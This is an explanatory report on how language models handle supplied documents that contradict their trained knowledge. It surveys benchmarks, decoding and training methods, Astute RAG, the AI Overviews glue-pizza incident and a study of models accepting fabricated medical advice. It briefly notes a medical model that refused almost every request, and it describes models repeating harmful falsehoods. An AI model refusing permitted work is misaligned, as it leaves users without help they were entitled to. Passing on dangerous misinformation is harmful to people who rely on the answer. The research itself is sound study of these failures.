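# When a supplied document contradicts what a language model knows

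## What it means for a document to contradict a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When it answers a factual question, it can draw on its training and on any text supplied with the question. Research on *knowledge conflict* covers cases where these two sources give different answers.

Suppose a user pastes a tourist brochure into a chat and asks when the Eiffel Tower opened. The brochure gives the year as 1899, but the tower opened in 1889. A current model asked the question without the brochure will almost certainly answer 1889. When the brochure is in the prompt, the model may answer 1899, answer 1889 without mentioning the brochure, or mention both years. The best reply depends partly on the user's purpose, which the prompt does not contain. Someone who wants a summary of the brochure needs its date, even though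 it is wrong, while someone writing a school essay needs the correct one.

Suppose the same brochure lists a ticket price higher than the one in the model's training data. Here the brochure may well be right, because prices, unlike opening years, change. A model that either always or never trusts the brochure will therefore get one of the two facts wrong.

### Where the two answers come from

*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state without any document, using only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a model can state that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889 because its training text mentioned the tower many times, and the weights shifted until the model produced that year. To find out what a model's parametric knowledge contains, researchers usually ask it a question with no document attached. They call the reply the *closed-book answer*. The *context*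 is the text in the prompt, including documents that a user pastes or a search system fetches. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) also counts the earlier conversation as context.

A model's parametric knowledge stops growing when training ends. Its *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 1,802 questions about events after their cutoffs. Without a document, the models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% correctly. Models don't reliably know about earlier events either. On 1,825 questions about events before the cutoffs, GPT-5.1 answered 78% correctly and DeepSeek-V3 only 41%.

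The common remedy for a cutoff is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system fetches documents from the web or a company's files and gives them to the model before it answers. The fetched documents can also be wrong. Pham Van and Tran (2026) recall in *Don't Pick a Winner* that in May 2024 a search engine showed users advice to add glue to pizza sauce, based on a joke in a forum thread.

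*Post-training* is the training after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In part of it, people compare replies to the same prompt, and the model is trained to make the kind they prefer more likely. A model that has only been pretrained might continue the brochure with another paragraph about Paris. After post-training, it uses the brochure to answer the user's question.

Xu and colleagues trace conflicts between documents and models to two main causes, outdated models and misinformation in documents. The brochure's opening year is a case of misinformation. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an outdated model, in which a function in a Python library changed after the model's training ended. The user supplies the new details, which are correct, but the model's weights still favour the old ones. The model cannot tell from the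 disagreement alone which of the two situations it is in.

### Three kinds of conflict

The survey by Xu and colleagues sorts knowledge conflicts into three kinds, and more recent work such as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the same categories. *Context-memory conflict* is between a document and the model's parametric knowledge, as in the brochure example. *Inter-context conflict* is between documents, as when the user pastes two brochures, one with 1889 and one with 1899. *Intra-memory conflict* is within the model itself, which answers the same question differently when the wording changes. Xu and colleagues attribute this to inconsistencies in the training data.

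Inconsistency within a model can be hard to distinguish from ignorance. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) documents cases in four open-weight models where the model prefers an outdated fact even though a suitable prompt can elicit the newer one. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of those cases. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) separates this internal conflict from conflict between a document and a model because added context gives some control over the document conflict. The date prefix result suggests that changing the prompt has some effect on internal conflict too.

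From here on, this report discusses conflict between a document and a model, and *knowledge conflict* without qualification means a case in which the document's answer differs from the model's closed-book answer. Inconsistency within the model still matters because if a model answers 1889 to one wording of a question and 1887 to another, it is unclear what the brochure contradicts.

### How an experiment produces a conflict

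Researchers rarely wait for a conflict to turn up. They make one, and with the brochure the procedure would run like this:

1. Ask the model when the Eiffel Tower opened, with no document. It answers 1889.
2. Ask again in other words, for instance in what year the tower first admitted visitors, and keep the question only if the answer stays the same.
3. Prepare a *counterfactual passage*, one that researchers write or edit so that it contains a falsehood. Some swap a name or number in an existing text, and others have a language model write a new one.
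4. Put the passage in the prompt and ask the original question again.
5. Sort the reply. An answer of 1899 is the document's, an answer of 1889 is the model's, and anything else, including a refusal to answer, is neither.

In Bae and colleagues' notation, *M* is the model, *q* is the question, and *M*(*q*) is the closed-book answer. A template takes *q* and *M*(*q*) and produces a contradicting context *c′*, and the reply to be classified is *M*(*c′*, *q*). Each model therefore gets contradicting contexts built from its own answers. A passage that contradicts one model may agree with another, so a fixed set of passages must be filtered before each new model is tested. Bae and colleagues stress that the labels do not indicate whether a reply is true, since a reply can match the closed-book answer and be wrong.

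Studies differ most in how they check that a model's answer is stable. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, keep only answers that hold across several phrasings. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, used multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept a question only if each of their five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, chose correctly at least 80% of the time. Of 142 usable questions, 86 passed. Lai and Huang ask each question once, which makes the test easy to repeat as new models appear but counts lucky guesses as knowledge. If a model guesses 1889 and then switches to 1899, the test records lost knowledge even though the model was only guessing.

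Experiments with planted passages show what a model does when it meets a conflict, but not how often working systems meet one. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that her group compared artificial test sets with evidence retrieved for real fact-checking and found that knowledge conflicts were rare in the retrieved evidence. Pham Van and Tran cite a figure of 57% for web queries that return contradicting paragraphs. If two paragraphs give different answers to a question, at least one of them must differ from the model's closed-book answer. The two findings are therefore unlikely to describe the same kind of query, unless most of the contradictions concern side details. The rate of conflict may differ between fact-checking and web search.

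### Two rates

Two numbers matter most in the results: how often a correct answer survives a false document, and how often a wrong answer gives way to a true one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, state both as conditional probabilities. With *survival rate* and *correction rate* as short names for them, they are:

- Survival rate = P(final answer right | closed-book answer right, document false)
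- Correction rate = P(final answer right | closed-book answer wrong, document true)

Take ten invented questions. Without documents, a model answers six correctly, the Eiffel Tower question among them, and four wrongly. A researcher then supplies a false document for each of the six and a true document for each of the four, and asks again, with these results:

| Final answer | Six questions: model was right, document is false | Four questions: model was wrong, document is true |
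|---|---|---|
| The model's earlier answer | 4 | 1 |
| The document's answer | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |

The survival rate is 4 out of 6, or 67%. The correction rate is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Seven of the ten final answers are right.

That total is a poor summary because it depends on how many of the documents are false. A program that ignores every document and repeats the model's earlier answers has a survival rate of 100% and a correction rate of zero, and gets six questions right. A program that copies every document has the opposite rates and gets four right. The first program scores higher only because the researcher made six of the ten documents false. With two false documents and eight true ones, it would get two right and the copying program would get eight.

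A test that uses only false documents has a worse version of the same defect, since a model can get a perfect score by ignoring every document. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) raised this point in *ClashEval* and built a test with both kinds of case. The models they tested are now old, but the results show why one rate is not enough. When only the document was right, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 90.3% of the time and that year's Claude Opus 90.1%. When only the model's earlier answer was right, GPT-4o kept it in 32.7% of cases and Claude Opus in 58.5%. The two models would have looked about equal if only correction had been measured. The questions that Luo and colleagues use can measure survival but not correction, because every model already answers them correctly.

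Published figures also use different denominators. Lai and Huang report that GPT-5.1, under a prompt that let it use both the passage and its own knowledge, gave the planted false answer on 42.7% of the questions about events before its cutoff. When the passage was true, it answered 92.3% correctly. It had answered 78% of these questions correctly with no passage, so most of those right answers did not correct an error, and the 92.3% is not a correction rate. Accuracy over all false documents cannot exceed closed-book accuracy, as Huang and colleagues note. If all ten documents in the invented example were false, a model that resisted every one would still get only six questions right.

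### Faithfulness and factual correctness

*Faithfulness* is agreement between the answer and the supplied document, whether or not the document is right. *Factual correctness* is agreement between the answer and the world. The two coincide when the document is true and come apart when it is false:

| | The document is true | The document is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows it | Faithful and correct: the brochure has the new ticket price, and so does the answer | Faithful and incorrect: the brochure has 1899, and so does the answer |
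| The model rejects it | Unfaithful and incorrect: the brochure has the new ticket price, and the answer is the old one | Unfaithful, and correct if the model's own answer is right: the brochure has 1899, and the answer is 1889 |

The condition in the last cell matters. A model that rejects 1899 and answers 1887, the year construction began, is neither faithful nor correct.

When the document is false, two tests can grade the same reply in opposite ways. Lai and Huang contrast their scoring with that of FaithEval, a 2025 benchmark that includes a task with counterfactual passages. An answer of 1899 would pass FaithEval's task, which rewards adherence to the passage, but fail Lai and Huang's test, which keeps the real-world answer as the standard. A higher score for "handling conflicts" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the test rewards following the passage or giving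 the real-world answer.

An answer can also be unfaithful to a document without contradicting it. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a record for a 45-year-old man with pneumonia that lists his treatment as "antibiotics". A model turns the record into a sentence and writes that he received amoxicillin. *SCOPE* classes the sentence as factual, since amoxicillin is a common prescription for pneumonia, but unfaithful. "Factual" seems generous, because nothing in the record shows that this patient took amoxicillin. The sentence is plausible, but a doctor who relied on it could be misled.

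The grid has no cell for a reply that gives both years and points out that they differ. Most experiments sort answers by source, so they don't capture this kind of reply. Luo and colleagues object to this and also score whether the model tells the user about the conflict.

Researchers hold four broad views on what the model should do with the brochure. The first is that it should answer from the brochure, because whoever supplied it wants to know what is in it. The second is that it should give the true answer, 1889, whatever the brochure contains. The third is that it should compare the brochure with its own knowledge and use whichever is more likely to be right on each question, which could mean its own knowledge for the opening year and the brochure for the ticket price. The fourth is that it should report the disagreement, so that the user knows 1899 is in doubt and can check it.

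## The view that the model should answer from the document

A model that follows this view answers 1899 when the brochure is in the prompt, even though it answers 1889 without the brochure. People who hold the view think that whoever supplied the brochure has already chosen the source, and that the model shouldn't overrule that choice unless that person asks it to, so the view doesn't depend on documents usually being right.

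### Why a model should stay with the text

A company pays for a RAG system because it wants answers from its own files, many of which are private. If an employee asks how many days of leave the staff handbook allows, the model has at best seen other companies' handbooks in training, so without the document it can only guess what a typical employer offers. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *CUB* that retrieval helps only if the model makes adequate use of what the system fetched.

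The document may also be newer than the model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times Argentina had won. LLaMA still answered "Two". A user who had pasted in the text to supply the 2022 win would have received an outdated answer anyway.

Some documents are false on purpose. A novelist may give the model notes on an invented world and ask for a scene set there, and factual corrections would spoil the scene. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) describes this problem in models from 2023 that had to write stories in which a given false statement was true. The stories by zephyr-7b-alpha all had much the same plot, in which people believe the statement is false until someone proves it true. GPT-3.5 Turbo often mentioned the statement but made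 little use of it in the story.

This view is strongest when the user asks for a summary. Suppose an editor at the tourist office wants a summary of the brochure to check for mistakes before it goes to print. If the model silently changes the brochure's 1899 to the correct date, 1889, the summary misreports the brochure and hides the mistake from the editor, who then prints the wrong date.

The last argument is that a reader can check an answer drawn only from a document without knowing the subject. Shi and colleagues describe a model that summarized an actor's obituary and gave his age as 82, which the article didn't mention. Anyone with the article can see that the age isn't there. If the model may add information from outside the document, the reader has to research each addition.

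### FaithEval's false science passages

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) tested whether models behave this way, using passages that contradict elementary science. They took school-level multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option in each. For the question of why a tree branch floats on water, the passage describes iron-like compounds in wood and early shipbuilders who used magnetized timber, so the expected answer is that wood is magnetic. A simple program then checked that each passage contained all the words of the expected answer, and about 1,000 questions passed.

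Ming and colleagues instructed each model to give the exact answer using only the information in the context. They counted a reply as correct if it mentioned the option that the passage supported. GPT-4o gave the true answer to 96.3% of the questions when it had no passage, but it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time when the passage was false. People scored 95% on a sample of the same items, so the passages were clear enough. All 18 models date from before mid-September 2024, so the scores may not apply to newer models.

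FaithEval's items don't fit the arguments above well. A passage on magnetic wood isn't private or new, and nothing marks it as fiction. A model that answers "buoyant" may have failed to follow the instruction, or it may have treated the passage as a mistake that the user would want to avoid. FaithEval gives a zero in either case. Someone who holds this view would say that the instruction to use only the context already required the model to answer from the passage.

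### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding uses real documents and longer answers. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that it has 1,719 examples, half kept private so that developers can't train on them. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), a user's request, and an instruction to rely on the document alone. In one, the document explains how American courts have interpreted a law on medical marijuana, and the user asks what the First Circuit concluded. Google DeepMind (2024) requires a reply to be comprehensive and "fully attributable" to the document.

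*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current scoring. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge every reply. A reply fails if even one informative claim lacks support in the prompt. The judges also reject replies that avoid the question, since a model could otherwise score well by writing almost nothing. One rejected summary of a report on wind energy stated only that wind is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The final score is the average of the two judges' scores.

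The December 2025 results include a separate test of closed-book knowledge:

| Model | Grounding in the document (%) | Closed-book questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

A model that can recall more facts isn't necessarily better at keeping to a supplied text. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about half as many closed-book questions as o3 but scored nearly twice as high on grounding.

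Small gaps in the grounding column deserve little weight because the judges are imperfect. On 320 replies that people had also rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human verdict 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. The human raters had accepted about four in five of those replies, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them slightly more often than either model. Cheng and colleagues chose the two judges using a measure that gives equal weight to accepted and rejected replies. Earlier scores came from other judges and aren't comparable, so Gemini 2.0 Flash's leading score of 83.6% on the first version doesn't mean that models have since become worse.

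FACTS Grounding also contains few, if any, deliberate conflicts. Its documents are ordinary web texts, and a model can fail by adding a true detail from its training. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model would repeat 1899 from the brochure.

### Passages in pairs

If the brochure had the correct year and the model answered 1889, nobody could tell whether it had read the date there or remembered it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, address this problem with a test that pairs two versions of each passage. The first contains the information needed to answer, and the second is nearly identical except that this information is missing, blurred or replaced with something irrelevant. The model should answer from the first version and reply "I don't know" to the second.

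The second version of the brochure might date the opening only to "the late nineteenth century". A model that still answers 1889 has drawn on its training, although it was told to use only the passage. The test counts the answer as an error even though it is true.

Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models, all with downloadable weights and at most 70 billion parameters. Of these, 35 answered without evidence clearly more often than they refused when the evidence was there. When the passage lacked the information, Qwen3.6-27B still answered 57% of questions with reasoning on and 28% with it off. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on did best overall. For 64% of questions, it responded correctly both when the passage contained the evidence and when it didn't.

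One part of the test bears directly on knowledge conflict, using 791 questions from ConFiQA, which supplies both a true and a counterfactual passage for each question. When the counterfactual passage replaced the true one, the share of replies that gave the passage's answer fell from 85% to 42% for Gemma-4-31B, from 86% to 35% for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 90% to 54% for Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning. Since the question stays the same, its difficulty can't explain the drop. Refusals explain only a little of it, since Gemma-4-31B replied "I don't know" to 13% of the counterfactual passages and 9% of the true ones. Most of the remaining replies to counterfactual passages probably gave the remembered answer, though the published scores class them only as wrong. So recent models of this size still fall well short of this view's standard, even with an explicit instruction.

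### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues proposed a way to close this gap without retraining the model. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. *Context-aware decoding* changes the scores before that happens:

1. Run the model on the question with the document, and record the logits.
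2. Run it on the question alone, and record the logits again.
3. For each token, multiply the first logit by (1 + a) and subtract a times the second.
4. Apply softmax to the results and choose a token.
5. Add the token to both prompts and repeat until the answer is complete.

The model thus samples from

softmax[(1 + a) · logits with document − a · logits without document]

where a is a number that the researcher sets. At a = 0 the method is ordinary decoding, and a larger a gives more weight to whatever the document changed.

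Take the brochure, treat each year as a single token, and ignore all other answers. The logits in the first two rows are invented:

| | Score for 1899 | Score for 1889 | Probability of 1899 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the brochure | 0 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| With the brochure | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| Combined, a = 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Combined, a = 1 | 2 × 2.0 − 1 × 0 = 4.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 3.0 = 0 | 0.98 |

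The brochure made 1899 about thirteen times as likely and cut the probability of 1889 by more than half. Context-aware decoding takes the ratio of each answer's probability with the document to its probability without it, raises that ratio to the power a, and multiplies the answer's probability with the document by the result. It then rescales the products to add up to one. The more the document raised an answer's probability, the more the answer gains, even if it was very unlikely beforehand.

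Shi and colleagues used a = 0.5 for summaries and a = 1 for knowledge conflicts. One of their tests, NQ-Swap, replaces the correct name in a document with a random one and counts the replacement as the right answer. LLaMA-30B gave the replacement 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method. FLAN-T5 XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and on unaltered documents the method lowered its score from 85.5% to 82.5%. These are old models, and the FLAN-T5 result suggests that the method helps less when a model already follows its documents.

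The method can also turn a right answer into a wrong one when the document is irrelevant. Suppose the brochure covers only the tower's paint. Without it, the model's logits are 1.0 for 1889 and 0.6 for 1887. With it, they are 0.9 and 0.8. The change is noise, and 1889 still leads. At a = 1, the combined scores are 0.8 for 1889 and 1.0 for 1887, so the model gives the wrong year even though the right one scored higher in both runs. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) calls this *neutral regression* and proposes a gate that keeps the no-document scores unchanged whenever the passage appears to add nothing.

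A variant called AdaCAD chooses a new value of a at every step. *CoCoLex* (2025), which compares such methods on legal text, explains that this value is the distance between the two probability distributions. AdaCAD therefore favours the document most strongly where the document contradicts the model most, including where the document is wrong. Running the model twice also takes double the computation of ordinary decoding, according to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025).

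### Training a model to prefer the source

Duong and colleagues found that changes to decoding barely improved models already fine-tuned on specialised tasks, such as turning tables into sentences. Their method, SCOPE, changes the model's weights instead. It needs examples that pair a source with a good text based on it, such as a Wikipedia table and a sentence describing it, or a BBC article and its summary.

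SCOPE first fine-tunes a model on half of the examples in the ordinary way. It then produces a deliberately unfaithful text for each source in the other half. The fine-tuned model, which sees the source, writes most of the tokens, but at random points the original model, which doesn't see the source, writes the next token instead. The resulting text is fluent and roughly on topic, with details that come from what the model generally tends to write. This method is close to context-aware decoding in reverse, since it mixes in the no-document predictions that Shi and colleagues subtract.

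The model then trains on pairs, with the good text as the preferred one. The loss for a source c, a good text y and an unfaithful text y⁻ is

−log σ( β · log[p(y|c) / p₀(y|c)] − β · log[p(y⁻|c) / p₀(y⁻|c)] )

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from, σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant. The loss falls as the good text becomes more probable relative to the unfaithful one. The method needs no human labelling. Duong and colleagues report improvements of up to 14% over existing methods on automatic measures of faithfulness, and both GPT-4 and human judges also favoured the results.

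SCOPE's sources are ordinary texts, so these results show fewer unsupported additions but don't show what happens when a source is false. Context-DPO, a related method from the researchers who built ConFiQA, applies preference training to cases where the source contradicts what the model knows. Zhang and colleagues tested models on false sources, using rewards instead of preferences. When the passage contained the answer, a model earned 1 point for giving it, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know". When the passage lacked the answer, the model earned 1 point for "I don't know" and lost 1 for anything else.

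After this training, Llama-3.1-8B handled both versions of a passage correctly for 75% of the questions that need a single fact, up from 40%. Although the training passages came from ordinary question sets, the model also followed false passages more often, giving the counterfactual passage's answer 47% of the time, up from 30%.

The pairing of passages mattered greatly. In another run, all the answerable questions needed one fact and all the unanswerable ones needed several. The same model then refused 96% of the answerable questions that needed several facts. It had apparently learned to refuse based on the type of question rather than on whether the passage held the answer.

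### The objection that obedience spreads errors

Neither the decoding formula nor the training rewards depend on whether the document is true. A method that makes a model more likely to accept a true claim, such as Argentina's third World Cup win, also makes it more likely to accept a false answer, such as 1899. The answers that NQ-Swap counts as correct are false, so when LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%, the model was repeating planted errors almost four times as often. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of tests for model safety, includes FaithEval, so a model can improve part of its safety results by agreeing with a document that says wood is magnetic. If a patient's hospital notes contain an error, a model that repeats it could do serious harm.

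Defenders of this view usually reply that checking the source is a separate job for the user or the retrieval system. Shi and colleagues seem to assume this division when they write of overriding prior knowledge with "reliable and trusted information". The division makes errors easier to trace and correct. If a model always follows the staff handbook, a wrong answer about leave comes from a wrong page, and correcting that page corrects every later answer. If the model sometimes substitutes its own belief, the company can't tell which answers came from the handbook. The model can also limit the harm from a wrong document by attributing claims to it, since "the brochure gives 1899" accurately reports the brochure even though the tower opened in 1889.

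The reply is convincing for the editor and the company, who chose their documents and can correct them. It is much weaker for someone who asks a web-searching assistant a question, because that person didn't choose the page and may never open it. The retrieval system may have picked the page for its relevance without checking the year. The model may then be the only part of the system with any evidence that 1899 is wrong, and under this view it has to leave that evidence out.

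## The view that the model should give the true answer

A pupil who asks when the Eiffel Tower opened wants to know about the tower, even if the prompt includes a brochure that gives a different year. Under this view, the model should answer 1889. It may use the brochure as evidence, but should set it aside when there is good reason to think its year is wrong.

### Why a model should correct the text

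Most people who ask a factual question want the true answer, and few care which document it came from. If the supplied document is wrong, an answer that faithfully repeats it is no use to them.

Many users can't check the answer either. Patients who can judge for themselves whether a treatment is safe have less need to ask. OpenAI reports that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week, according to an editorial excerpted in HIFA's *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026).

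An assistant can also make an error more convincing. A joke on a forum comes with signs that it is a joke, such as the username and the replies underneath. The assistant leaves those signs out and restates the claim in the same tone as its correct answers.

This happened in May 2024, soon after Google's search engine added AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model writes from search results. Fortune (2024) reported that one advised users to mix "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce, and another recommended eating rocks for their minerals. Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overview tells you to eat glue* traced the glue advice to a decade-old joke on Reddit. The advice about rocks came from a satirical article that had reappeared on the website of a geological software company. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from 30 May 2024, hardly any other page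 discussed how many rocks to eat, so the system linked to that one.

Pham Van and Tran write that the model behind these answers knew better. Google's post doesn't give the model's closed-book answers, so this is a guess, though a fairly safe one. The fixes Google listed were to include less satire and forum content in the answers and to show no overview for nonsensical questions. Neither relies on the model's own judgement. People who hold the first view would approve of handling the problem outside the model, but people who hold the second would want the model to catch the glue advice as well, because no filter will remove every bad page.

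### False recommendations in hospital notes

An error about pizza is easy to laugh at, but one in a patient's notes could kill someone. Omar, Sorin and colleagues published a large test of medical errors in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a statement from the medical school behind the study, lists the materials:

- real discharge notes, which a hospital writes when a patient leaves, with one fabricated recommendation added to each
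- common health myths from Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote and validated

One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. A patient who followed that advice instead of going to an emergency department could die. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a detailed summary of the study, reports that two physicians inserted the false recommendations and that physicians chose 140 Reddit examples from more than 760 posts.

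Each model first received a neutral prompt. Science-Based Medicine, a website about health claims, quotes one: "Review the following recommendation and indicate if it contains any medically incorrect information." Ten other versions added a fallacious argument to the same material, such as an appeal to popularity. The researchers counted a model as susceptible when it accepted the false claim.

Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts. The other accounts that give a number of models put it at 20, and most of those give 3.4 million prompts. The study had 158,000 neutral prompts. Adding ten reworded versions of each makes about 1.7 million. Asking separately about false content and fallacies would double that to about 3.5 million, so both prompt totals may be right. The figure of nine models remains unexplained.

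HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that, under neutral prompts, the models accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 cases, or 31.7%. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes but only 8.9% for Reddit posts, and it was also low for the physicians' scenarios. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of material. If models accepted the scenarios about as rarely as the Reddit posts, discharge notes must have made up roughly 60% of the prompts.

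The models varied even more than the materials. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model from March 2025, accepted 63.6%. Science-Based Medicine reports that gpt-oss-20B, from August 2025, had the lowest practical rate. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, also names Llama-3 and MediPhi, a medical model that scored 0% because it refused almost every request. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. The small models raise the average, so 32% is probably too high for the large assistants that most people use in late 2026.

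Authoritative phrasing made little difference. When a prompt stated that a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience fully endorsed the recommendation, and then asked whether the model considered it correct, acceptance rose from 32% to 35%. The endorsement raised acceptance for discharge notes and scenarios but made no clear difference for Reddit posts. A warning that ignoring the advice would have serious consequences raised acceptance from 32% to 34%. An appeal to popularity had a much larger effect, cutting acceptance to 11.9%.

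Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that the wording of a claim affects these models more than its correctness does. The comparison between notes and Reddit can't establish that, because the two sets contained different claims. Models were probably trained on many rebuttals of popular myths, but nobody had rebutted recommendations that two physicians had just made up, such as avoiding citrus before laboratory tests. The low rate for the scenarios also counts against Klang's explanation, since physicians wrote those too. However, discharge notes are longer and more realistic, so their form may still have some effect.

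The study supports the view that a model should give the true answer by showing a real danger, but it doesn't establish why the model accepts false advice. A model that accepts the note's advice about cold milk may know better and defer to the note, or it may not know that the advice is dangerous. Telling these apart would require asking the model about milk and bleeding without showing it the note. The neutral prompt also told the model to look for errors, which a patient who wants a note explained in plain language wouldn't do, so acceptance could well be higher in ordinary use. But the susceptibility rate counts only accepted falsehoods, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

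### How Astute RAG looks for the right answer

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, designed a method that aims for the true answer whether it comes from the documents or from the model. It needs no retraining, only a sequence of instructions:

1. The model sees the question without any documents and writes a short passage from memory. It may reply "I don't know" instead.
2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or external.
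3. The model puts passages that agree into one group, keeps conflicting ones apart and discards irrelevant ones. It records which passages went into each group.
4. For each group, the model proposes an answer and states its confidence, based on how credible the sources are and how well they agree.
5. The model gives the answer with the best support.

In the standard version, a single prompt covers steps 3 to 5, so the whole procedure takes two calls to the model.

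Retrieved passages can override the model's memory. When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model wrote from memory that it was Zachary Levi. Four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, and one seemed to support Levi. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee. In another case, the model was asked who won the Oscar for best actor in the year of *Titanic*. Most of the retrieved passages were irrelevant, and ordinary RAG gave no answer. Astute RAG matched the model's memory of Jack Nicholson with the one passage that mentioned him, and answered correctly.

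Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,042 questions, each with ten passages from Google Search. About 70% of the passages didn't contain the answer. The percentages of correct answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, were:

| Questions | No documents | Ordinary RAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (Natural Questions) | 47.1 | 44.4 | 52.2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 82.0 | 76.7 | 84.1 |
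| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 50.4 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| Obscure subjects (PopQA) | 29.8 | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| All | 54.5 | 55.5 | 61.7 |

Documents made Claude worse on general questions and trivia, where it already knew many of the answers, and better on biomedical and obscure questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same pattern. Astute RAG raised Gemini's overall score from 53.7% to 59.2%.

On 19.2% of the questions, Claude's answers with and without documents disagreed and one of them was right. The answer without documents was right in 47.4% of these cases and the answer with documents in 52.6%, so always preferring one source would have been little better than choosing at random. Astute RAG chose the right answer in about 80% of them, and settling these conflicts accounts for roughly 5 of the 6 points it gained over ordinary RAG.

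The grouping seems to matter more than the extra passage. Claude's score fell to 53.6% with GenRead, a method that added a passage from the model's memory without sorting the results. Removing the labels for memory and external sources lowered Gemini's score by only 0.6 points.

Step 4 treats agreement between memory and a retrieved page as confirmation, but the model's memory also comes largely from web pages. If a myth appears widely online, the model may have learned it from the same sites that the search returns, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. If the brochure is the only document, there are two groups with one passage each, and the model can choose between 1889 and 1899 only by relying on its own opinion of the brochure.

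### Corrections, private facts and news

The main objection to this view is that a model can't give the true answer if it doesn't have it. It can only guess at a company's leave policy or at news from after its cutoff. Corrections are a bigger problem for this view, because they always contradict the model. If a user pastes in a new ticket price, a model that relies on what it learned in training would reject it.

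Astute RAG partly avoids this by letting the model write "I don't know" in step 1. If it does so for the leave policy, there is no remembered answer to conflict with the handbook. The problem remains when the model's answer is out of date, as with the old ticket price, because the model can't distinguish it from a fact that is still true.

Pham Van and Tran measured in 2026 how much false context harms a model's answers. They gave models questions with a small set of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and could make those facts true or false without changing the question. Their score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as neither. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the methods that follow the context or leave the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were true, and between −57 and −74 when they were false. Astute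 RAG avoided most of the damage from false facts, scoring −8, but lost much of the benefit of true ones, scoring 40.

Astute RAG outscores a method that gets 68 on correct contexts and −65 on wrong ones only when fewer than about two thirds of the contexts are correct. In a company with well-kept files, far more than two thirds should be. Across all of Pham Van and Tran's contexts, which also included incomplete and contradictory ones, Astute RAG scored 21.7 with Qwen, while a single prompt telling the model to weigh both sources scored about the same, 22.6. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Astute RAG scored 10.1 and the single prompt scored 27.5.

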